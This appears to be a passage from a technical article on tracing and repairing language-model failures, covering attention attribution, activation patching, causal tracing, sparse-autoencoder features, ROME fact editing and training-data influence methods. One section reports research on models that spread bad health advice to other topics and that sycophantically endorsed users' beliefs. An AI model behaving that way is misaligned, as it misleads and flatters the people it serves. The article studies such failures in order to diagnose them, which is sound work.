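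AT2 scores can also improve answers. Each HotpotQA question requires two passages, which are mixed in with irrelevant ones. When the researchers kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and asked again, the models answered more accurately. Selecting passages by average attention or by 32 ablations helped less.

AT2 adds up separate scores, so it can miss an answer that depends on two passages in combination. Some passages with high scores may also support a word the model did not write, because attention helps determine the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not only the one the software draws. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its heads probably draw on evidence for both. Because the researchers used ablations both to train AT2 and to judge it, the method inherits any problem with ablation.

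When a model writes out its reasoning, a passage may affect an early step, which then affects the final answer, so comparing the passage directly with the answer can miss the link. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through the intermediate text. On mathematics problems, this method matched the effects of ablation 16% more faithfully, on average, than direct attribution did.

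### Why a head attends to one token and not another

AT2 can indicate that an answer depended on a certain word, but not why the model used that word. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and it continued with "Sally". An earlier analysis had shown only that the model copied the name from its first appearance.

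Their method breaks down the score a head computes before the softmax. A separate network, trained on the model's activations, expresses the vector at each position as a sum of features, which are patterns that stand for recognisable properties. Because the score is the product of a query and a key, it can be written as a sum over pairs of features, one from the query's position and one from the key's. The researchers rank the pairs by size and also calculate how much each head contributes to the link they want to explain.

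For "Sally", important pairs involved a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed that feature from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensate when some stop attending. Switching off one head that took part in a failure may therefore have no visible effect.

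Another experiment produced a wrong answer with a known cause. Asked whether a banana is yellow, the model says "Yes", and asked whether it is red, it says "No". The team found one group of heads that attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another that does so when it doesn't. In the question about yellow, they weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, only in these heads' queries. The first group then attended less to "banana" and the second group more, and the model answered "No".

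This kind of evidence is stronger than an attention map because the researchers predicted the effect of a change and then made it. It is also much harder to get, because it requires access to the model's activations and a trained set of features. Those features leave part of each activation unexplained. In a multiple-choice question, the researchers found that heads attended to the right option because of a "correct answer" feature, but they could not trace how the model had computed that feature because of the unexplained part. The method also explains each attention score separately, but the softmax makes positions compete, so a head may attend to a passage mainly because the alternatives scored even lower.

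### Tracing a wrong answer to a passage

Suppose an assistant answers questions from a company handbook and tells a customer they have 14 days to return a purchase, when the correct period is 30 days. An engineer saves the full prompt, measures how often the mistake occurs, and divides the handbook into passages.

If the model's attention weights are available, the engineer can rank the passages with AT2, or with average attention if there are no trained coefficients, leaving out the first token and any separators. The engineer then deletes the top passage, changes nothing else, and reruns the prompt as many times as the failure rate requires. Any deletion may change the answer, so the engineer also tests deleting a different passage of similar length instead. For a handbook with ten passages, the engineer can skip the ranking and delete each passage in turn. Deleting passages in turn also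 works for most commercial models, which do not reveal their attention weights.

If the mistake disappears only when the top passage is missing, the engineer should read that passage. It may contain an old policy, in which case the fault is in the handbook. Or it may say that refunds arrive within 14 days, in which case the model has confused two periods. Changing "14" to "12" in the passage would test the connection more precisely. If the assistant then says 12 days, it is taking the number from the passage.

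If the mistake remains, the passage may still have contributed. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, distinguish a necessary passage, whose removal spoils an answer, from a sufficient one, which can support the answer alone. They gave models cybersecurity questions with six relevant passages each and measured how much the passages improved accuracy. With Qwen3-32B, the passage that one attribution method ranked highest provided 86% of the improvement on its own, but removing it lost only 25%, because other passages could replace most of what it supplied. The engineer should therefore also run the prompt with only the top passage, and with several high-ranking passages deleted together.

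The model may also have learned the same information in training. Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned models on the source of half the passages and found that the rankings changed considerably, although the passages were the same. With three of the four methods they tested, scores tended to fall after fine-tuning. They also tried to use the scores to tell whether information came from a passage or from the model's parameters, but the best result was 52% correct, when guessing would give 50%.

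A more direct check is to ask the question without the handbook. If the assistant still says 14 days, its parameters alone can produce the mistake, and correcting the handbook may not remove it.

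## Locating the responsible parts of the network and changing them

If the assistant still says 14 days without the handbook, the engineer has to look inside the model. In ordinary software, an engineer can pause a program at a breakpoint, change a variable, and let the program continue to see whether the failure goes away. The nearest equivalent for a neural network is activation patching, which replaces an activation during one run with its value from another run.

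### Copying an activation between runs

Activation patching needs two similar inputs that lead to different outputs. *PatchLens* (2026) uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The engineer runs both prompts and saves the activations from the first. The engineer then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing one activation, at one layer and position, with its saved counterpart. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. Repeating this at other layers and positions shows where the model holds this information.

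In the braking network, the obstacle under a bright sky is the failing run, with h1 = 1 and h2 = 1. The obstacle under a dull sky is the successful run, with h1 = 2 and h2 = 0. The engineer can copy values in either direction:

| Run that receives the value | Value copied in | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | h1 = 2 | 1 | brake |
| Failing | h2 = 0 | 1 | brake |
| Successful | h1 = 1 | 1 | brake |
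| Successful | h2 = 1 | 1 | brake |
| Successful | h1 = 1 and h2 = 1 | 0 | do not brake |

Copying either good value into the failing run makes the car brake, but copying a single bad value into the successful run changes nothing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying from the successful run tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the right behaviour, while copying from the failing run tests whether it is necessary for that behaviour. An engineer who only copied single values from the failing run would wrongly conclude that neither hidden unit matters. Copying single values from the successful run can mislead in the same way when the right output needs two good values at once, because restoring either one alone then has no effect.

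Other heads may also compensate for a changed head, which hides part of what that head does. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

Patching also finds only the parts that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre locates the parts that deal with the landmark, while translating the Colosseum prompt into Italian locates the parts that deal with language. For the 14-day mistake, the engineer might compare the failing question with a similar one about a product whose period the assistant gets right. Patching would miss a part that handles both questions the same way, even if that part contributed to the mistake.

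### Tracing a fact through a language model

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a well-known early use of patching on language models. The researchers used it to investigate where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts such as the city where the Space Needle stands. Each layer of a transformer contains attention and a small feedforward network called an MLP, which processes each position separately.

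Causal tracing runs the model three times. In the first run, which is normal, the model predicts "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which obscures the subject, so the model usually gets the answer wrong. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one activation to its value from the normal run. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" between the second and third runs measures how much that activation matters.

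Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, almost half the loss. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes the subject's name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

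Researchers have since mostly stopped using random noise. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a model can still find the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, so they recommend using a second real prompt instead.

A map made by changing one part at a time can also miss interactions. For example, patching a head might raise an answer's score by 0.5, but it may not do so after an earlier head is changed. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) calculated how much single patches leave undetermined in an idealised case where activations affect each other linearly. If the output is a cubic formula of five activations, the formula has 56 coefficients, but patching the activations one at a time can determine at most 16 independent combinations of them, leaving the other 40 dimensions (71%) undetermined.

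The remedy is to measure a head's effect twice, once with the earlier head unchanged and once with it changed. Kadu and colleagues did this for two connected heads in GPT-2 small that help identify which person in a sentence receives something. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, so a single measurement was a good guide for this pair. They call the result exploratory, partly because the comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

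### Finding features

Patching a whole layer or head is often too coarse to explain a failure, but single neurons are hard to interpret. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers use a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to look for more meaningful units. OpenAI describes the resulting features as directions in activation space that people can often interpret.

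The autoencoder converts a vector of activations into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero. It multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the original vector. Training lowers the rebuilding error and penalises the use of many features at once. Suppose two neurons have activations of (2, 2), and the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The autoencoder could use the first two directions, each at strength 2, but the penalty pushes it to use only the third. Researchers name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

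### Drawing a graph of one decision

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used features to build attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model reached one output. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, whose features approximate the outputs of the model's MLPs. For the prompt under study, they replaced the MLPs with these features, added a correction for whatever the features missed, and fixed the attention weights at their values from the original run. The altered model then gives exactly the same output on that prompt as the original.

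With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a weighted sum. If two earlier features have strengths of 2 and 1, and their connections to a later feature have weights of 0.5 and −0.3, they contribute 1.0 and −0.3, for a total of 0.7. The researchers calculate all these contributions, draw them as arrows and remove the minor ones.

The model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each led to features for writing that word's first letter in the right place in the acronym, and these led to "DAG".

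These graphs explain only part of what a model does, as Ameisen and colleagues measured in several ways:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Same next token when features replace the MLPs without corrections, small 18-layer model | 50% |
| Average error in imitating the MLPs, 18-layer model | 11.5% |
| Average error in imitating the MLPs, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Share of important inputs inside one example graph that came from identified sources | 80% |
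| Share of the effect on the output, in the same graph, that led all the way back to the prompt | 61% |

The 50% figure comes from prompts the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it leaves out the easiest cases. The last two rows differ because small gaps add up along a path. If a feature near the output depends on an earlier one that the graph cannot explain, the path stops there.

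A graph is also a hypothesis about the original model, since the features may reproduce an MLP's output through a different computation. Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by switching off features and measuring how much later features changed. The sizes of these changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graphs' predictions. The predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after an intervention but much less accurate many layers later. *DifFRACT* (2026), which draws similar graphs for an image generator, also tests them by intervening in the original model.

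Because the attention weights are held fixed, a graph can't show why a head attended to one token and not another, which Kamath and colleagues later studied. Ameisen and colleagues say this made some graphs "essentially useless". Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even though a model may fail because a feature that should have been active was not. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer. Other features suppress these when the model recognises a name, and if they are wrongly suppressed, the model may invent an answer. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up person, Michael Batkin.

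The overall shape of a graph may help flag failures before anyone interprets its features. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studied models that answer from retrieved documents, as the handbook assistant does. Correct answers tended to have deeper and better connected graphs, while answers unfaithful to the documents had more fragmented ones. The paper uses this difference to train a detector, but a detector alone does not identify what to repair.

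### Debugging unwanted responses at OpenAI

OpenAI researchers have used features to look for the cause of a behaviour rather than of a single output. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) started with prompts that the same model sometimes answered well and sometimes badly, to find the features that made the bad answers more likely.

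The direct test would set each feature to its average value and measure how much less likely the bad response became. Their autoencoder typically had two million features, so this would have taken two million runs per response. They estimated all the effects at once with a gradient:

δ = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the model's activations at one token of the prompt, and ā is their average over many prompts. The gradient g measures how the loss on the response changes with the activations, and a lower loss means a more probable response. If g·d is −0.5 and the feature is 2 units above its average, δ is 1.0, so removing the feature should raise the loss by about 1.

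They repeated the calculation for the good response to the same prompt and subtracted the result. If g·d is −0.1 for the good response, its δ is 0.2 and the difference is 0.8. A feature that makes any response more likely, such as one for fluent English, largely cancels out. Averaging over tokens and many pairs of responses reduces the noise further.

They tried the method on two models. One had learned during fine-tuning to give inaccurate health information, and had begun to behave badly on other subjects too. The other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. They used 35 pairs of responses from the first model and 148 from the second, and chose the 100 features with the largest differences for each model. They then tested these features by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations or subtracting it while the model writes. GPT-5 graded the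 new responses.

Many of the chosen features increased or reduced the unwanted behaviour. For comparison, the researchers chose another 100 by an older method, which looks for features whose activity differs most between a faulty model and a healthy one. Fewer of these affected the behaviour, and their average effect was smaller. The gradient method can also find candidate features without a healthy model.

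The same feature ranked first for both models. It responded to heated political writing and promoted words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable". Adding it to healthy models increased broad bad behaviour by 53% and unwanted agreement by 40%, more than any other feature tested. Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" feature.

Steering showed that this feature can produce both kinds of failure. This is weaker evidence that the feature caused the original failures to the same degree, because steering can push the feature far beyond its usual strength, and the steered responses were often aggressive and extreme. The gradient estimate can also be poor when a small change has no effect but a large one does, a problem that integrated gradients was designed to address. An engineer would therefore want to subtract the feature from the faulty model and check whether the original failures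 disappear while good responses stay good.

### Learning which parts matter

Patching parts one at a time is slow, and gradients can be inaccurate for large changes. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a score for each part of a model, such as an attention head or an MLP, while keeping the model's own parameters fixed.

At each training step, the method chooses at random how many parts, k, to keep. Parts with high scores mostly keep their activations from the original input, and the rest mostly receive activations from a contrasting one. The method measures how well the model still gives the original answer and uses the gradient to improve the scores. The share of its own activation that a part keeps is:

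share = σ(score + c)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the method picks c so that the shares add up to k. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, keeping one part gives shares of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. Keeping two gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every share rises as k rises, so the smaller selections are contained in the larger ones. One training run therefore produces a complete ranking.

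On the leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four language models, the method averaged 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95. The score measures how much of the full model's preference for the right answer over the contrasting one remains when only the top-ranked parts keep their original activations. A score above 1 means that this preference is stronger than in the full model, which can happen because the selection leaves out parts that weaken it.

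Arora and colleagues point out that the benchmark also gives little weight to very small selections, which an engineer would find easiest to inspect. They added a measure of how well small selections preserve the right answer. By this measure, their method did better than integrated gradients for some types of part and slightly worse for others. A single training step of their method gives, on average, a version of the integrated gradients scores, and further training improves on them. The method's rankings differed from those of weaker gradient methods mainly for MLPs and were similar for attention heads.

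The method can also rank changes to parameters. It compares a model before and after fine-tuning and learns which changed weights produced a new behaviour. In two Llama models, restoring 1% to 2% of the weights to their earlier values reversed one behaviour that fine-tuning had added, with little change in general abilities. The search needs a saved copy of the model from before the fault appeared, much as bisection needs a version of a program that worked.

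### Writing a new fact into the parameters

Meng and colleagues followed their tracing experiment with a method for changing a fact directly, called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats one matrix W in an MLP as a memory that turns a key, the vector for a subject, into a value, a vector with information about that subject. To edit a fact, ROME computes the subject's key k and searches for a value v that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes the matrix so that the key produces the new value:

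W_new = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C summarises the keys found in ordinary text, and it steers the change away from directions that many other subjects use. Without this adjustment, an edit can also change the outputs for other keys. Suppose W leaves every vector unchanged, and the subject's key (1, 1) should now give (3, 1). Without C, the formula gives a new matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), which turns (1, 1) into (3, 1). The unrelated key (1, −1) still gives (1, −1), but the key (1, 0), which partly overlaps with the edited one, now gives (2, 0) instead of (1, 0).

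Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false facts into GPT-2 XL, for example that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They counted how often the model favoured the new answer for the edited subject and the old, correct answer for similar subjects:

| Method | New answer, same wording | New answer, other wording | Correct answer, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
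| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning changed the fact but damaged answers about many similar subjects, which ROME mostly preserved. However, ROME changes a fact in only one direction. Changing the model's answer about where the Space Needle is does not change its answer about Seattle's best-known landmark. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) confirmed that edits to GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B carried over poorly to reversed statements and synonyms. It argues that ROME changes associations between particular words more than it changes knowledge. An engineer who used ROME to change "14 days" to "30 days" would need to test related questions, such as whether a customer can return something after three weeks.

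### Whether the location of a fact shows where to edit it

ROME seemed to confirm causal tracing, because tracing pointed to MLPs in the middle layers and editing worked there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues checked whether this match held for individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and then edited each fact at different layers. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit should work better at a layer where the fact has a strong tracing effect.

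The tracing effect at a layer did not predict how well an edit there would work. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that editing methods usually change, yet edits to those layers still succeeded. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last.

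Hase and colleagues then tried other editing methods and tasks that seemed closer to tracing, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation. It helped most when the team edited the model to give the right answer to a prompt with a noisy subject, the same artificial situation that tracing uses.

Their explanation is that each layer adds information to what earlier layers have produced, so an edit in one layer can override a fact recalled in another. Tracing shows where a model carries a fact during a run, but not where changing the parameters would work best. Likewise, the braking network's failure can also be removed in more than one place, by repairing either h1 or the output of h2.

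Tracing can still help to find a general region to edit, even though it does not help to choose a layer for a particular fact. In Meng and colleagues' results, edits generalised best on average at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, where tracing effects were also strongest. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped to identify the role of MLPs at that token. Their experiments covered two older models and short factual statements, so results may differ for other behaviours.

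*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines whether a successful edit to one part of a model is evidence that the part is responsible for the behavior. Hase and colleagues had already warned that a successful edit may not be evidence of where the model stored a fact, because edits elsewhere may work just as well.

Matryoshka attribution's experiment with weights avoids part of this difficulty because it ranks weights by the effect of restoring their earlier values, which is the same kind of change as the eventual repair. Its success is consistent with the findings of Hase and colleagues, who measured where information was during a run and then made a different kind of change. An engineer who wants to edit a model should likewise try the edit itself in several places and compare the results on the failing prompt, on rewordings of it, and on related questions the model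 used to answer correctly.

### Tracing a part of the network to its training examples

An engineer who finds a part that helps cause a failure may also want to know which training examples shaped its parameters. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) estimates this by adapting a standard method for measuring the influence of training examples. The adapted method estimates how an example affected a score for one part's behaviour, rather than the model's overall loss, and includes only that part's parameters in the calculation.

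The researchers mainly studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "B" next. The researchers ranked the training examples from the period when these heads formed in four small Pythia models (14 million to 160 million parameters), then retrained the models with changed data.

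Leaving out the highest-ranked examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads. Repeating them made the heads form faster. Doing either with the same number of random examples had little effect. Many of the top examples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of meaningless characters. The team also had a language model find the patterns in these examples and write programs that generate similar text. By the end of the test period, adding this text to the training data had raised the induction scores of the four models by 10% to 16%.

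The retraining makes this stronger evidence than a ranking alone. But the models trained without some examples eventually developed induction heads about as strong as those in the other models, and the heads still grew when the researchers ignored 95% of the examples during the critical period. The top examples mainly affected how quickly the heads formed, because the models could learn the same skill more slowly from much of the remaining text.

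The method also leaves out indirect effects. An induction head depends on an earlier head that records the previous token, so a training example may help the induction head by improving the earlier one. Chen and colleagues also applied the method to models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but they lacked the resources to retrain them, so they only inspected the examples ranked most influential. Deleting the examples that most influenced a harmful part of the network may therefore delay that part without preventing it from forming.

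## Estimating which training examples caused an output

When the handbook assistant says 14 days even without the handbook, it must have learned that answer in training. An engineer with access to the training data can look for text that supports the answer, such as an old returns policy that gives 14 days. The engineer can also look for the examples that caused the answer, meaning those whose removal from the training data would have changed it.

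The training examples that support an output often differ from the ones that caused it. If thousands of shops in the training data have a 14-day policy, each policy supports the answer, but removing any one of them would probably change nothing. An example can also cause an output without resembling it. In the braking network, an oversized training step on an obstacle under a bright sky made the car brake on an empty road under a dull sky.

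### Searching for text that supports an output

The simplest way to search the training data is to look for the model's exact words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo language models. The Allen Institute for AI develops these models and publishes their training data, which for the 32-billion-parameter model contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

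Scanning all this text for every response would take far too long, so the tool sorts it in advance. It treats each word in the data as the start of a passage that runs to the end, and puts these passages in dictionary order. For the text "to be or not to be", the sorted passages are "be", "be or not to be", "not to be", "or not to be", "to be" and "to be or not to be". If a model writes "to be or else", this would fall between "to be" and "to be or not to be" in the list. The longest match must be with one of these two neighbours, and here it is "to be or", from the second. One lookup therefore finds the longest match from a given starting word in the response, and the tool runs the lookups for all starting words in parallel.

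The tool then keeps the matches with the rarest combinations of tokens, which tend to be long and unusual phrases. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by the distinctive words they share with the whole conversation. In a test on 98 conversations, finding the matches and documents took 4.46 seconds on average. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool showed documents containing the same words, and a user could open the original web page to check the claim.

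Liu and colleagues warn that a retrieved document may not have caused the response, or even support it. The phrase may appear in a document only because the writer is denying it. In an early evaluation, a human expert rated the relevance of the top-ranked documents at 1.90 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3.

Exact search also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, which interrupt exact matches. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, the matches broke into short pieces that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first.

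Similarity search can find reworded sources. It uses a separate network to turn each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, and ranks documents by how close their vectors are to the response's. However, a document can rank highly because it is about the right subject, even if it doesn't contain the answer.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) measured how often this misleads a search. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about invented people, places and events, and trained nine other models on them. They asked questions that only one article and its rewritten versions could answer. The collection also included decoys, which kept an article's topic and much of its wording but left out or changed the facts needed for the answer. The best of eleven search methods put a real source in its top ten for 37.3%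 of responses. A ranking model trained to distinguish real sources from decoys reached 52.2%. These averages include questions the researchers disguised, for example with role-play or irrelevant text, so answers to ordinary questions may be easier to trace.

### Predicting the effect of removing one example

To find out whether a training example caused an output, an engineer could remove the example, retrain the model and see whether the output changes. Doing this for each of a million examples would take a million training runs. An influence function uses the already trained model to estimate the effect of removing each example, without retraining.

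Suppose training has found the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss over n examples. To study one example z, we give it a little extra weight, ε, so that training now minimises:

(1/n) Σ L(z_i, θ) + ε·L(z, θ)

At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero:

(1/n) Σ ∇L(z_i, θ) + ε·∇L(z, θ) = 0

If ε changes slightly, θ has to move to keep the gradient at zero. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives:

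H·(dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. The example z had a weight of 1/n to begin with, so removing it means setting ε to −1/n:

Δθ ≈ (1/n)·H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

Multiplying Δθ by the gradient of the loss on a test output gives the estimated change in that loss.

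The formula can be tested on a model with a single parameter, θ, that always predicts θ. Its training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10. The loss on a value x is ½(θ − x)², so the best θ is the mean, 4. The second derivative of each loss is 1, so H = 1. The gradient for the value 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. Removing 10 should change θ by ¼ × (−6) = −1.5, to 2.5. The exact new value is 2, the mean of the remaining three numbers.

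For a test value of 2, the loss is ½(4 − 2)² = 2 and its gradient is 2. The formula predicts a change of 2 × (−1.5) = −3, which is impossible because the loss started at 2 and can't fall below zero. Retraining brings the loss to 0, so the true change is −2.

The formula makes two simplifications here. It uses the curvature of all four losses, although only three remain after the removal, so it predicts three quarters of the real change in θ. It also treats the test loss as a straight line with a slope of 2, although the slope falls to zero as θ approaches 2. For the other removals, the predicted θ is closer to the true one:

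| Value removed | Predicted θ | True θ | Predicted change in test loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 5 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.67 | +1.0 | +1.56 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 4.33 | +0.5 | +0.72 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2 | −3 | −2 |

The formula gives the correct sign for all four changes and ranks them correctly from the largest increase to the largest decrease. But it estimates the largest effect for 10, when removing 1 changes the loss more. Influence functions are accurate for small changes, so they tend to be least accurate for highly influential examples, which are the ones an engineer most wants to find. Most single examples in a large dataset have a tiny effect, so the estimates for them can be much more accurate.

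The table also shows that the training example most similar to the test example may not be the one that most affects the output. A similarity search would rank the training value 2 first because it is identical to the test value, but removing the value 1 or the value 10 has a larger effect.

### Avoiding the costly inverse

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a version of GPT-2 with 125 million parameters, it would have about 1.6 × 10^16 entries, which would take about 62 petabytes to store at four bytes each. Inverting the matrix would be harder still.

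Leaving out the inverse of H can change which example looks most influential. Suppose a model has two parameters, the test gradient is (1, 1), and training examples A and B have gradients of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying the gradients directly gives both examples a score of 1. If H has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the full formula gives A a score of 0.1 and B a score of 10, before dividing by n. Removing A hardly shifts the first parameter because the loss rises steeply when that parameter moves. The loss rises much more slowly when the second parameter moves, so removing B shifts it further.

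TracIn is simpler to calculate but has this error. A training step on example z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate, so it changes the test loss by about −η times the dot product of the test gradient and the gradient of z. TracIn adds up these products over several saved checkpoints, which requires a gradient for every training example at each checkpoint.

TRAK shrinks the matrix it has to invert by multiplying each gradient by a random matrix. This shortens the gradient to perhaps a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients, and a matrix with that many rows and columns is easy to invert. TRAK averages its results over k checkpoints or separately trained models, so it needs k gradients for every training example and every output under study, but it stores only the shortened versions.

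EK-FAC approximates the Hessian one layer at a time. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 10^12 entries. EK-FAC approximates that part with two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, and corrects their scale. It can save the training gradients, which takes a lot of disk space, or recompute them for each new set of model outputs.

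Unrolling methods follow the effect of an example through training, so they don't need the inverse Hessian. Leaving an example out of one step shifts the parameters slightly, and every later step changes that shift. With plain gradient descent, each later step multiplies the shift by I − ηH, where η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian at that step. The SOURCE method divides training into a few segments and treats the curvature as constant within each, so it needs only a few checkpoints.

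*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the derivative exactly. It works backwards from the output through every training step, recording how much the output would change if each example in that step had slightly more weight. One backward pass covers the effect of every training example on one output. Saving the model at every step would take too much space, so for T steps MAGIC keeps about log T saved states and recomputes the others as needed. In practice, this takes three to five times as much compute as ordinary training. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) applied the underlying technique to models with up to 2 billion parameters.

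| Method | How it deals with the inverse | What it stores | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Leaves it out | Several checkpoints | One gradient per example at each checkpoint |
| TRAK | Shortens the gradients first | Shortened gradients | k gradients per example and per output |
| EK-FAC | Approximates each layer separately | Two main matrices per layer, and gradients if reused | Fitting the approximation, plus one gradient per example |
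| SOURCE | Follows training in a few segments | A few checkpoints and their approximate Hessians | An approximation and gradients for each segment |
| MAGIC | Follows every training step | Saved training states and the order of the data | Three to five training runs per output |

For a single output of a small image classifier, TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC. But MAGIC needs a new backward pass for every output, while TRAK and EK-FAC can reuse most of their computation across outputs. MAGIC therefore suits an engineer who wants to explain one failure and can repeat the original training run exactly. Someone who has only a finished model can apply MAGIC to their own fine-tuning of it, but not to the earlier training.

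MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which a small change to an example's weight has a proportionate effect. Many standard training programs are not smooth. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

Even an exact derivative gives only a straight-line estimate. If training on the four numbers runs until θ reaches the mean, MAGIC also predicts that removing 10 gives 2.5.

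### Scoring the estimates by retraining

To check such estimates without retraining for every example, researchers retrain the model with random subsets of the data removed and record its loss on a chosen output each time. They add up the influence scores of the removed examples to predict how the loss will change. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes over many subsets.

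There are six ways to remove two of the four numbers. The formula predicts that removing 1 and 2 raises the test loss by 2.5, but the true increase is 8.1. It predicts that removing 3 and 10 lowers the loss by 2.5, but the true decrease is 1.9. The rank correlation between the predicted and true changes over all six pairs is still 0.90. A high LDS therefore means that a method orders the subsets well, even if the sizes of its predicted changes are far off. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC to plot them beside the true losses, whereas MAGIC's were already about the right size.

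Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, compared four methods on GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They retrained it 400 times and averaged the scores over 50 outputs:

| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 |

TrackStar shortens its gradients to handle very large datasets, which probably explains part of its low score.

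MAGIC's lead may also come partly from the kind of test it was designed for. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the random starting parameters and the order of the data, so the removed examples are the only difference between two training runs. MAGIC predicts how removing them would have changed the model from one particular run. Methods such as TRAK and EK-FAC instead aim to predict the average over many random starts, and a single model can differ from that average for reasons unrelated to the removed data.

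When the random start does vary, it lowers everybody's scores. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that this noise divides the ordinary (Pearson) correlation by:

√(1 + r/R)

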